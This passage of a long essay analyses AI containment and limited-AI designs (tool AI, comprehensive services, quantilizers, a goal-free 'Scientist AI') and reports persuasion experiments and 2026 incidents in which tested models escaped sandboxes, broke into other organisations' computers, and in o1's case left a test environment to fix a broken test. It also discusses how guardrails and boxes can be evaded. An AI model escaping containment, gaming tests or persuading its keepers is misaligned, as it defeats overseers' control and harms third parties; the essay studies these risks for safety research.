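He also answered three objections. Some people thought a tool would need to go out and collect data to score its options. Karnofsky replied that it could work from the data it had, and could display a request for more along with its reasons. Others expected the first very capable AI to arise by rewriting its own code, which they thought would make it an agent. He doubted this, and suggested that self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. The last objection was that somebody would build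 an agent anyway to gain power over rivals. Karnofsky accepted that this might happen, but thought anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theory of safe goals.

The design's weakness is that its limit on capability takes very little redesign to remove. Karnofsky counted it as an advantage that programmers can choose what happens after the calculation, but a programmer who can replace "carry out" with "display" can also change it back. A laboratory with an extremely capable tool could turn it into an extremely capable agent with one short piece of code.

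### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the same year, in an essay that focused on the word "display". He pointed out that Google Maps can draw its result on a map, but the reasons for a chess computer's move may lie in billions of positions. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted. If they asked for a plan that people can understand, the machine would have to predict what readers would believe after each possible explanation, and choose between explanations on that basis. A tool that does this looks much more like a system that tries to influence people.

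His example, simplified from a reader's comment, is a patient who asks the machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It answers that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Whether this could happen depends on what the machine scores. If it scores each treatment by how the patient would do after taking it, frightening him doesn't improve any treatment's score. If it instead scores each message by what happens after he reads it, the wording is part of what it scores, and a frightening message may score highest. Drexler later made this distinction in his work on AI, where he argued that advice can be excellent without anyone optimising it for acceptance. He also warned that competition may favour systems that tell people what they like to hear. WebGPT learned partly from people's preferences between answers, which is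 closer to the second kind of scoring.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the calculation would be simple. Karnofsky had sketched it as a loop that tries every possible action, but even Google Maps doesn't try every route. Mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to find a method that solves any Rubik's cube in 20 moves. A planner that could improve on work like that would have to do original computer science, and its answers would depend both on the score its makers chose and on which plans its methods found easily.

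His reply shows that building a safe tool would take much of the expertise needed to build a safe agent, but not that the two are equally dangerous. The objection to boxing about products applies fully to tools, since somebody will synthesise the cancer drug. The objection about persuasion applies if the makers let the machine choose its words by their effect. The calculation about a thousand escape attempts applies only if the tool has some reason to try to escape.

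### Why agents might win anyway

Even a safe tool would be of limited use if everybody preferred agents. Yudkowsky noted that trading programs place orders within microseconds and can't wait for a person to approve each one. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, adds that systems which choose their own actions learn better. He uses "actions" broadly, to include choosing which part of an image to examine closely, how long to compute and which example to study next.

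Suppose the protein laboratory knows that an enzyme stops working somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, and wants to find that temperature to within a tenth of a degree. It would need on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if it always tested the middle of the remaining range, because ten halvings divide the range into 1,024 parts. Gwern cites theoretical results with the same pattern.

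Gwern also uses the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that had never come up in human games. Gwern argues that a tool limited to records of expert play is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, because those records leave out the terrible mistakes that experts avoid.

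These examples show that choosing what to learn from is valuable, but most of the choices stay inside the computer. AlphaGo's experiments used a simulated board, and the finished program still only picked Go moves. In the enzyme example, the machine could display "test 50 degrees next" and a chemist could do the rest, which is how Karnofsky wanted a tool to request data. The delay at each step hardly matters for ten tests, but it would for ten million attempts at controlling a robot arm.

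*Tools want to become agents* gives a different reason for expecting the change. If an owner asks a tool for the best plan the owner's resources allow, those resources include the tool. If the tool is very intelligent, the best plan may often be to let it run things. The owner can read that recommendation and refuse, but a company that is losing to its competitors may not want to.

A more recent objection is that developers may no longer have Karnofsky's choice. He assumed that programmers write the calculation and the execution as separate steps, but developers now train neural networks whose inner workings nobody wrote. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants this. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 went outside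 its test environment to fix a broken test, and adds that the laboratories are trying to build agents anyway because their customers want them. The o1 case is some evidence against the hope that a highly capable model will be a tool by default, but weaker evidence against deliberately training one, because o1's developers had rewarded it for solving problems, not for staying passive.

*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* accepts that tools are easy to turn into agents, but calls this "hardly an argument" against studying tools as a line of alignment research, since methods for building a well-behaved agent would also help someone build a bad one.

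### Drexler's many services

In 1986 Drexler suggested confining machines more intelligent than people. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) relies on a different idea and includes a section headed "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed". It proposes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with bounded resources. Together, these systems could eventually do everything people want from a superintelligence, including developing further services.

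The protein laboratory might use one service to search the literature, another to propose sequences, a third to predict which of them are poisonous and a fourth to look for faults in the proposals. When chemists need something new, they could ask a development service to build it. The technology as a whole can improve very quickly, but no single system has to rewrite itself, remember everything or pursue a goal after its task is over.

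People who think the whole would still behave like one agent often appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising a numerical measure of value, called utility. Drexler replies that these conditions are easy to meet, since a system that never acts satisfies them, and so does one that values every outcome equally. The theorem also concerns a single chooser, and a group of consistent choosers need not maximise anything. The service that proposes sequences and the service that criticises them can work against each other, as the chemists want.

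Drexler also expects efficiency to keep services narrow. Engineers who optimise a racing car end up with a vehicle that can't carry a busload of passengers. If developers have to pay for computing, they will likewise remove whatever a translation program doesn't need, such as the ability to plan a vehicle's route. More optimisation would then make a service safer, provided the task is bounded and the scoring penalises side effects.

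He applies similar reasoning to knowledge. A system may infer some things its makers never gave it, but not everything, since nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from physics alone. This is a sensible reply to the strongest readings of "That Alien Message", but it is much less help when a service needs that kind of knowledge to do its job.

### When services add up to an agent

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler, doubted many of its conclusions. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that it is hard to be sure each service is safe if the services are powerful, and hard to combine them into something that competes with a single general agent if they are weak.

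Ngo gives his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write about them. People also use the same mental abilities for most of their work, so it may be more efficient to build those abilities into one system than to rebuild them for every task.

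A person or system also has to decide which services to use. For new and complicated projects, Ngo expects this to require an overseer service that understands the world broadly and carries out plans over long periods. If the overseer has a goal of its own, it can use every other service to pursue that goal. It would not need to be able to design a protein, for example, because it could call on a service that can.

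Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. That would leave a combined system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous. He wrote in his report that services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour through their interactions, and that people might deliberately build systems to make as much money as possible.

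This objection is serious because it applies even if every service stays within its limits. A capability test on each component could find nothing wrong, since only the combination would have the planning ability. The laboratory would have to test the combination as well, and limit what the overseer may request and for how long. Some of those limits would be access limits, so a design meant to avoid boxing may end up boxing its most general part.

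Other parts of the case against boxing become much weaker. A service that maps one input to one output can't wait for a better opportunity the way Bostrom's patient planner does. Drexler adds that fixed functions can't negotiate with one another, which removes one way for a critic and a proposer to collude. But the harmful product is as much a problem as before, and the four services would probably produce it faster.

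Later developments in AI weakened the proposal in a way Ngo had partly foreseen. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, still accepts much of it but argues that it neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Readers had come away expecting developers to train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler continued to describe general intelligence as something a flexible system of services can have, and applied the framework to language models.

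A translation service built on a foundation model may only translate, but the underlying model still contains knowledge of chemistry and can write software. Anyone who removes the instructions that restrict it to translation can use those abilities at once. The instructions are therefore an access limit, although from the outside the service looks like one of Drexler's. A capability limit would require developers to train a smaller model that keeps only what translation needs. Drexler similarly suggests that a general and possibly risky system could help produce compact ones without its dangerous knowledge or goals.

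Ngo's last argument is that most technical research should deal with agents even if services are safer, because cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine tenths removes 4.5. But research on services could also change which kind of system people build. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent if they build agents and 5 per cent if they build services. Research that led them to choose services in one case out of nine would also remove 5 points, a ninth of the 45-point difference. Ngo thinks it unwise to rely on everyone's cooperation, and with these figures his argument holds only if research on services would change fewer than one decision in nine.

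### Taylor's quantilizer

A system can also be dangerous because it searches too hard for the highest score. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which deliberately stops short of the maximum. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a machine told to make money on the stock market, whose score doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. Because the score leaves out something the machine's owners care about, the plan with the best score may be terrible.

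The quantilizer begins with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans a careful human trader might write. It ranks these plans by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random, weighted by how often the trader would write it. If *q* is 1, it imitates the trader, and as *q* approaches 0, its choice approaches the highest-scoring plan the trader might ever write.

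Taylor's safety result has a short derivation. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the trusted source chooses action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer does. Let *c*(*a*) be the action's hidden cost, which is never negative and need not be known.

1. The retained actions had a total probability of *q* under *D*. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by *q*. It gives every other action a probability of 0. (If an action lies across the cut-off, the quantilizer counts only part of it.)
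2. Therefore *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action.
3. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under *D*.

Suppose the trader is equally likely to write any of 1,000 plans, and exactly one of them would crash the market, at a cost of 1. The expected cost of copying the trader is 0.001. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps ten plans. If the disastrous plan is among them, it has a one in ten chance of being chosen, so the expected cost is 0.1, which is exactly the limit the formula gives (0.001 ÷ 0.01).

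| Fraction kept (*q*) | Plans kept | Highest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% |

The guarantee in the last row is useless, because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. More generally, when the formula is used to bound the probability of a disaster, it provides no protection once *q* is as small as the trusted source's own risk, and it offers little reassurance well before *q* gets that small.

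According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no method can get a higher expected score than a quantilizer under the same kind of limit. If the designer may make no action more than 100 times as likely as the trusted source does, the highest expected score comes from making the best actions 100 times as likely until their probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does this.

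### Where the bound runs out

A trader makes many decisions, and if each of 100 independently carried the full 10 per cent risk, at least one disaster would be almost certain. To keep the total near 10 per cent, the risk of each decision would have to be about 0.1 per cent, and with *q* = 0.01 the trader's own risk would have to be one in 100,000. Nobody can confirm a risk that small by watching a trader for a few months.

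If the quantilizer chooses one complete plan for the whole period, the factor of 100 applies only once. But if it chooses each of ten steps separately from the best 1 per cent, the resulting plan may be up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as it was under the trader. Each step may look like something the trader would do, even though the trader would never have combined all ten. For example, borrowing heavily on Monday may be safe for the trader only because he always repays on Tuesday, and a quantilizer that chooses each day's step separately might borrow without repaying.

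The trusted distribution also limits how useful the system can be. If a human chemist would think of a brilliant enzyme once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a *q* of around one in a million to find it reliably. Keeping the bound on the chance of disaster at 10 per cent would then require a chemist who causes disaster no more than once in 10 million attempts.

WebGPT shows that these figures are practical at a modest scale. Its best version submitted the highest-scoring of 64 answers from a model that imitated people. An answer can be selected only if it is among the 64, so selection makes no answer more than 64 times as likely as it is in a single attempt. If the imitating model wrote a seriously harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the selected answer would be harmful at most 0.64 per cent of the time, however badly the scoring model judged harm. The guarantee does not limit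 how often the imitating model itself writes harmful answers.

Quantilizers and oracles limited to a fixed list of answers are restricted in different ways. The list restricts what the oracle can say, and people have to judge every answer on it. A quantilizer can produce very long plans that nobody has checked, but it can make a manipulative one at most 1/*q* times as likely as the trusted source did. Somebody who has rejected boxing might still reject quantilizers as a kind of box, because choosing the best of 100 trusted options conveys about 6.6 bits of information, which resembles the limit on the oracle. The problem of repeated attempts does apply to both, as the 100 decisions show. Both limits are also easy to remove, and in a quantilizer anyone with access to the program can make *q* smaller.

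### A scientist with no goals

The most ambitious of the four proposals aims for a system with great understanding and no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, presented it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) with twelve co-authors, including Michael Cohen, who had designed the agent in the sealed room. The paper divides agency into intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and the pursuit of goals. The proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence and have as little as possible of the other two.

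The Scientist AI would have two main parts. A world model would generate theories that might explain the available data and give each a probability, and an inference machine would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions. Today's chatbots learn to imitate what people write and to please the people who rate them. The Scientist AI would instead treat a written sentence as something to explain. If many people have written that a drug is safe, one explanation is that the drug is safe, and another is that its manufacturer paid them.

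Keeping several theories matters most when a likely theory is reassuring and a less likely one is not. Suppose the world model gives a 90 per cent probability to a theory on which a new protein is harmful one time in a thousand, and 10 per cent to another on which it is harmful 40 per cent of the time. A system that trusted only the first theory would report a risk of 0.1 per cent. The combined estimate is

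0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.09%,

which might well persuade the laboratory to stop.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system to help human scientists, to study how to build safer AI, and to act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate was too high.

Their main safety claim is that more computing power should make the Scientist AI both more accurate and safer, because it is meant to approach the correct probabilities, given its data and starting assumptions. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, becomes more dangerous as it gets better at pursuing it. If every question has one correct probability, the system also cannot choose between equally good answers to serve some purpose of its own.

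This guarantee has the same weakness as Cohen's earlier one, because it describes the result of unlimited training. A real system would be a neural network that approximates the right probabilities, and its errors might follow a pattern. If training produced a network with a goal, that network could answer nearly every question correctly and make its errors only when they mattered. The design doesn't reward this behaviour, which is an advantage over training an agent, but the mathematics of the ideal case doesn't rule out such a network.

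Some questions also have no single correct answer. If a famously accurate machine forecast a 5 per cent chance that a bank would fail this week, customers might leave their money in the bank. If the forecast were 90 per cent, they might withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Either forecast could come true because people had read it. Asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast restores a single answer, but it has the same drawback as the counterfactual oracle.

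A person could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. Karnofsky's tool AI has the same problem, though the Scientist AI would calculate its answer more carefully. Limiting who may ask such questions would help, but that is a limit on people's access to the AI.

An honest Scientist AI doesn't try to persuade its readers or look for ways out, so objections to boxing based on an AI's skill at either have little force against it. They apply again when the Scientist AI guards an agent, because an agent that keeps proposing actions until one gets through is like the prisoner with a thousand attempts. Permanently blocking the agent after its first clearly harmful proposal would reduce its chance of success, as the same measure did for the box.

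Bengio, Cohen and other colleagues worked out some of the mathematics for a guardrail before the full proposal appeared. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), they derived limits on the chance of harm when nobody knows which theory is true. Roughly, the guardrail finds a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, and uses that theory's estimate of the chance of harm. For the new protein, that could mean using 40 per cent instead of 4.09. Such caution protects people if the pessimistic theory is right, but it also blocks many harmless actions. The paper left open how to turn these results into a practical guardrail.

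In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the Scientist AI. That year's paper presented a design and a research plan but no trained system, so it does not measure how closely a real network would approach the correct probabilities, or how much useful science the network could do without goals.

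## Does containment fail before a system becomes useful?

An imperfect box could hold for a while, as its supporters expect, and still fail to contain a sufficiently capable system, as opponents of boxing expect. The two sides disagree about whether a system becomes worth using while people can still contain it, and about how long that period lasts as systems improve.

Some AI systems have already become useful without containment failing. ChatGPT was useful to millions of people when it could only exchange text and was far too weak to break out of anything. Coding agents do paid work in sandboxes. The open dispute is about stronger systems, such as those a laboratory might want for alignment research.

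Whether containment fails first depends on what the system is built to do. A system that designs proteins could become very useful long before it became hard to contain, but one that looks for flaws in software gets better at escaping as it gets better at its work. Parmy Olson, in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face*, compares such a system to a prisoner who specialises in picking locks.

### How persuasive AI systems are

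The gatekeeper argument holds only if a system can change a determined person's mind, and for years the main evidence for this was a handful of AI-box games. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, measures a related skill in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI persuader, without saying which. They compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

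The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. They were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
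|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

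Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A keeper could impose the same limit on a boxed system by capping the length and frequency of its messages. This would remove the superhuman part of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but the system would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists other advantages that a cap would not remove. An AI can draft many replies and send whichever seems most likely to work, and it never tires of a conversation. To counter these advantages, keepers would also have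 to limit the system's computing power and keep their own shifts short.

### A gatekeeper who has been warned

Moving someone's opinion of a government policy by 13 points falls far short of persuading a gatekeeper to open a box. The participants had not been told to resist, and changing their minds cost them at most £1. A gatekeeper would know that the system might want to get out, and could lose his job or worse by helping it. He also has to act, which takes more than a change of opinion. He would presumably keep the box shut even if his willingness to open it rose from 2 to 15 on a scale of 100.

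Some of the results are less reassuring. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of humans. The researchers also cite work in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. A gatekeeper may therefore get very little protection from knowing that he is talking to a machine. He might get more from knowing that it is trying to manipulate him, but these experiments didn't test that.

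In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations, and found that the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading doesn't help if the gatekeeper releases the system the same day. A compulsory wait before any release would give the effect time to fade, but nobody measured how much of it remains after a day or a week.

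The keepers also decide whether to rely on the system's work, and the experiments resemble that decision more closely. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. Knowing more about the issue helped only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. A chemist knows far more about proteins than these people knew about policy, so the result may not apply to her. But it gives more reason to worry that keepers will wrongly trust a reassuring summary of a new molecule than that they will agree to let the system out.

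### Two readings of the 2026 escapes

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in 2026, models the two companies were testing got out of environments meant to isolate them, and some broke into other organisations' computers. None of the published accounts describes a model persuading a gatekeeper to let it out. Most of the commentary is about the OpenAI models that in July attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

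Some commentators saw the incident as confirming an old prediction. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre at Georgetown University, writes in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that AI developers had long expected something like it and that the best of them still don't know how to prevent it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, finds it so predictable that he can't see why anyone changed their mind. He also thinks the limited damage shouldn't reassure anyone, since the first rain at the edge of a hurricane is light too. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that models had left sandboxes before, and that staff always tried to patch the holes but could never patch everything "a creative AI can do".

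Others blamed the escape on poor containment. Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, writes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". She quotes Dan Guido, founder of the security firm Trail of Bits, who told TechCrunch that it was "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Rafe Pilling, of the security company Sophos, said in IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that such a test should be run on machines with no physical connection to the internet (an air gap). Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited high-risk systems like those in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that this one was never truly sealed off.

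Kyle Saunders, in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*, objects that a misconfiguration suggests a single mistake, whereas the OpenAI employee described a familiar kind of event. That is a fair reason not to treat the July incident as bad luck. It is weaker evidence that good isolation would fail, because a company that keeps building weak sandboxes would also see repeated escapes.

Some of the commentators and companies have an interest in a particular interpretation. Klonick notes that OpenAI's account of its failure also advertises how capable its models are. On the other side, TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome, and its author runs a software company.

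In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls all attempts at control futile, but this doesn't clearly support the first reading. The attempts he lists are restrictions on users, export controls, blocked queries, kill switches and pauses in research. He doesn't list isolating a model during a test, and he calls the incident a major security failure.

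### What the escapes show about weaker systems

None of these systems was superintelligent. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent did not invent a wholly new hacking method. Gary Marcus writes in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that it was trying to cheat on a test and had not set itself any larger goal. The claim that no box can hold a superintelligence therefore remains untested, but the escapes show that getting out of an ordinary sandbox takes much less ability than Vinge's prisoner had.

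That is awkward for supporters of imperfect boxes, who expected them to work best against moderately capable systems. The result fits Babcock and colleagues' warning about flaws in isolation software, but they also wanted several different barriers, and OpenAI's test had few besides the sandbox. The company had switched off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. According to the employee who spoke to Booth, it also didn't monitor models under evaluation by default. Saunders cites a Reuters timeline in which the agent first tried to get out around 9 July and OpenAI's staff found the signs on 18 or 19 July.

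The case therefore shows what happens when one safeguard fails and nobody is watching, and it is poor evidence about defence in depth. It also suggests that an escape by a system at this level can be reversible, since OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model and the immediate damage was limited.

### What each reading predicts about a well-built box

Both readings predict that ordinary sandboxes will keep failing, so another failure would do little to show which is right. They differ on whether isolation also fails when competent people fund it and build it well.

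If the problem was how the containment was built, the same models on disconnected machines would have attacked nobody, and neither would next year's models. Escapes should then become rare at laboratories that adopt strict isolation, however capable their models are, and continue at the others. Olson thinks an air gap would almost certainly have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

If the old prediction is right, better containment only delays the failure until a stronger model arrives, or shifts it from the computers to the people who carry results out of the room. Peter Wildeford, of the nonprofit AI Policy Network, told Booth that laboratories should strengthen containment and also prepare for a world in which "even best practices aren't really good enough".

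Suppose someone gives these two readings even odds. She thinks OpenAI's environment had a 95 per cent chance of failing if the old prediction is right, and an 80 per cent chance if construction was the problem. After the failure, she should give the old prediction a probability of

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%,

which is barely more than before. Now suppose that the laboratory had used an air gap instead, and that the chances of failure were 30 per cent and 3 per cent. A failure would have raised the old prediction from 50 per cent to 91 per cent. If the air gap had held, the figure would have dropped only to 42 per cent, because even people who expect every box to fail eventually wouldn't be very surprised to see a good one hold today's models.

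### How long the useful period could last

Olson lists several drawbacks of strict isolation: an air gap is expensive and slows everything down, researchers can't easily get what they need during a test, and they may learn less about how a model behaves in real conditions. A stricter box therefore raises both the level of ability a system needs to escape and the level it needs to be worth running inside the box. The range in which a system is both useful and contained widens only if the first level rises more than the second.

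Suppose a system becomes worth using in a particular box at a skill level of 1 and can escape at 16, and its skill doubles every six months. The useful period lasts four doublings, or two years. If improvements to the box also double the escape level every two years, the gap shrinks by one and a half doublings a year, and the period lasts two years and eight months. It lasts indefinitely only if boxes improve at least as fast as the systems inside them.

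The Center for AI Safety thinks that making containment robust will probably take years of work on computer security, and that AI capabilities will advance much faster unless developers deliberately slow down. This is plausible for sandboxes, which are software and contain bugs, but less convincing for air gaps, which governments and defence organisations already use for sensitive computing. However, an air gap doesn't stop a system from influencing the people who guard it, so the persuasion results matter most for the best-isolated systems.

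The useful range may be narrowest for tests of dangerous abilities. To measure how well a model can attack computers, a laboratory has to run the model without its usual restraints, even though it may be good at such attacks. Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls such evaluations "extremely important" in a comment that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. A test with a fixed set of problems can in principle run on disconnected machines, though, so an air gap should hinder it less than it would hinder a coding agent that keeps downloading other people's software.

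### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers would need to agree on what counts as a good sandbox before an escape, because afterwards anyone can say the sandbox was bad. TechRadar describes a March 2026 classification that divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each layer's strength from 0, where nothing enforces the boundary, to 4.

Independent teams could use grades like these to build environments of each strength, tell the same models to escape from all of them, and repeat the trial with every new generation. The results would show how capable a model must be to escape each grade, and how quickly models are reaching that level. Anthropic has run one such exercise. Saunders reports that the company told an early version of its Mythos model to escape from a secured sandbox, and the model did. A single model in a single environment can't show a trend. Successful containment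 would also be weaker evidence than an escape, because Bostrom's patient planner would have reason to fail on purpose.

The persuasion question needs experiments with warned gatekeepers who lose a painful amount of their own money if they release the system. Researchers could randomly vary whether the system's messages are capped and whether one person or two must approve a release. Another experiment could give reviewers work with planted faults and count how often the system talks them into approving it. Both kinds of trial should also record how much useful work the system does under each restriction, since the question is whether containment can hold a system that is useful.

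Laboratories could supply other evidence now by publishing how many tests they run, how those tests are isolated, and how many end in an escape. The known incidents are only the escapes, and without the total number of runs they don't show how often containment fails. Booth reports that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose even the July incident. New laws in California and New York require a report only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

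## Can a limited system do enough, and stay limited?

A laboratory that can't trust its boxes could run a less capable system instead. Most objections to this reduce to the concern that a system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to matter.

Bostrom argues that stunting a system poses a dilemma. If engineers stunt it too little, it may find a way to make itself more intelligent and then take over, but if they stunt it too much, it is just another piece of dumb software. He accepts that a severely stunted system is safe, but points out that somebody else's system could still set off an intelligence explosion, perhaps slightly later.

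The worry about stunting a system too little depends on treating intelligence as a single quantity, so it hardly applies to a program that can only design proteins. But however good that program is, it does nothing about a rival laboratory that is building an unrestricted system.

### Yudkowsky's weak pivotal act

Yudkowsky generalised that last point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He calls an action a pivotal act if it prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is an AI system burning all the graphics processors on Earth. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take.

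His argument against relying on weak systems runs roughly as follows:

1. Within about two years of the first group, several others will be able to build an AI that could destroy the world, so it isn't enough for one careful group to hold back.
2. Somebody therefore has to do something that stops all the others.
3. People can't do this by themselves now, or they wouldn't need to wait for an AI.
4. An AI that can do it has great power over the world, so it can't be safe merely because it is weak.

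Yudkowsky concludes that nobody has named a weak pivotal act because there isn't one.

He is persuasive that the act itself is dangerous, since a device that could disable every AI chip would be a terrible weapon even if the program that designed it had no goals. But it doesn't follow that the program could deceive its operators or escape a box, especially if its makers trained it only on chemistry.

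### Whether one system has to do the whole job

The argument also assumes that an AI has to end the danger in a single act, without much help from laws, treaties or other safety work. If these do part of the job, a limited system can matter by doing another part.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, treats safety as depending on progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate its risks, and "capability restraint", which means slowing or steering AI development when safety requires it. This restraint is a policy for the whole field, not a limit on what a particular system can do. Carlsmith expects AI systems to help with technical safety research and thinks they may also make new forms of restraint possible. He is less hopeful about restraint because it depends mostly on political decisions.

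A limited system could also make waiting less dangerous. Other disasters can happen during a delay, and Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. Even if a safe superintelligence would remove that risk completely, another year's delay is worthwhile for civilisation if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If the protein designer helped people make vaccines so quickly that the yearly background risk fell by half, the year's safety work would have to lower the risk from AI by only about 0.05 points, so a longer delay could be worthwhile even if the designer didn't stop any rivals.

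Delay is harder to justify if only people alive today count, since about 0.75 per cent of them die each year and a superintelligence might have saved them. Even then, Carlsmith thinks several years of delay would probably be worthwhile, as long as the risk from AI starts fairly high and falls quickly at first.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky, because useful tools don't prevent extinction if one reckless laboratory carries on. But a limited system can be worth building without stopping such a laboratory itself. It might make the world safer while something else restrains the rivals, or simply do the job its makers wanted, such as designing an enzyme to break down plastic.

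It is uncertain how much people would give up by using only limited systems. In 2025, Anthony Aguirre proposed building tools instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith agrees that there may be a great many harmless applications, but guesses that people will give up more than Aguirre hopes.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A program built for one task never acquires other abilities. But most developers want a general model that lacks particular knowledge, and they have two main ways to get one. Data filtering removes text about a subject before training, while unlearning trains a finished model to lose what it has learned about the subject.

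*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They measured this knowledge indirectly, using questions about fairly harmless neighbouring topics.

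The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of technical terms. The stricter version removed every flagged document, 8.42 per cent of the main training set and 9.36 per cent of the smaller set for the final phase. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those it classed as harmless, so only 4.96 per cent of that set was removed. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

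The standard test was easy to game. It has four options per question, and a model that always picked the longest answer would score 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge or common sense.

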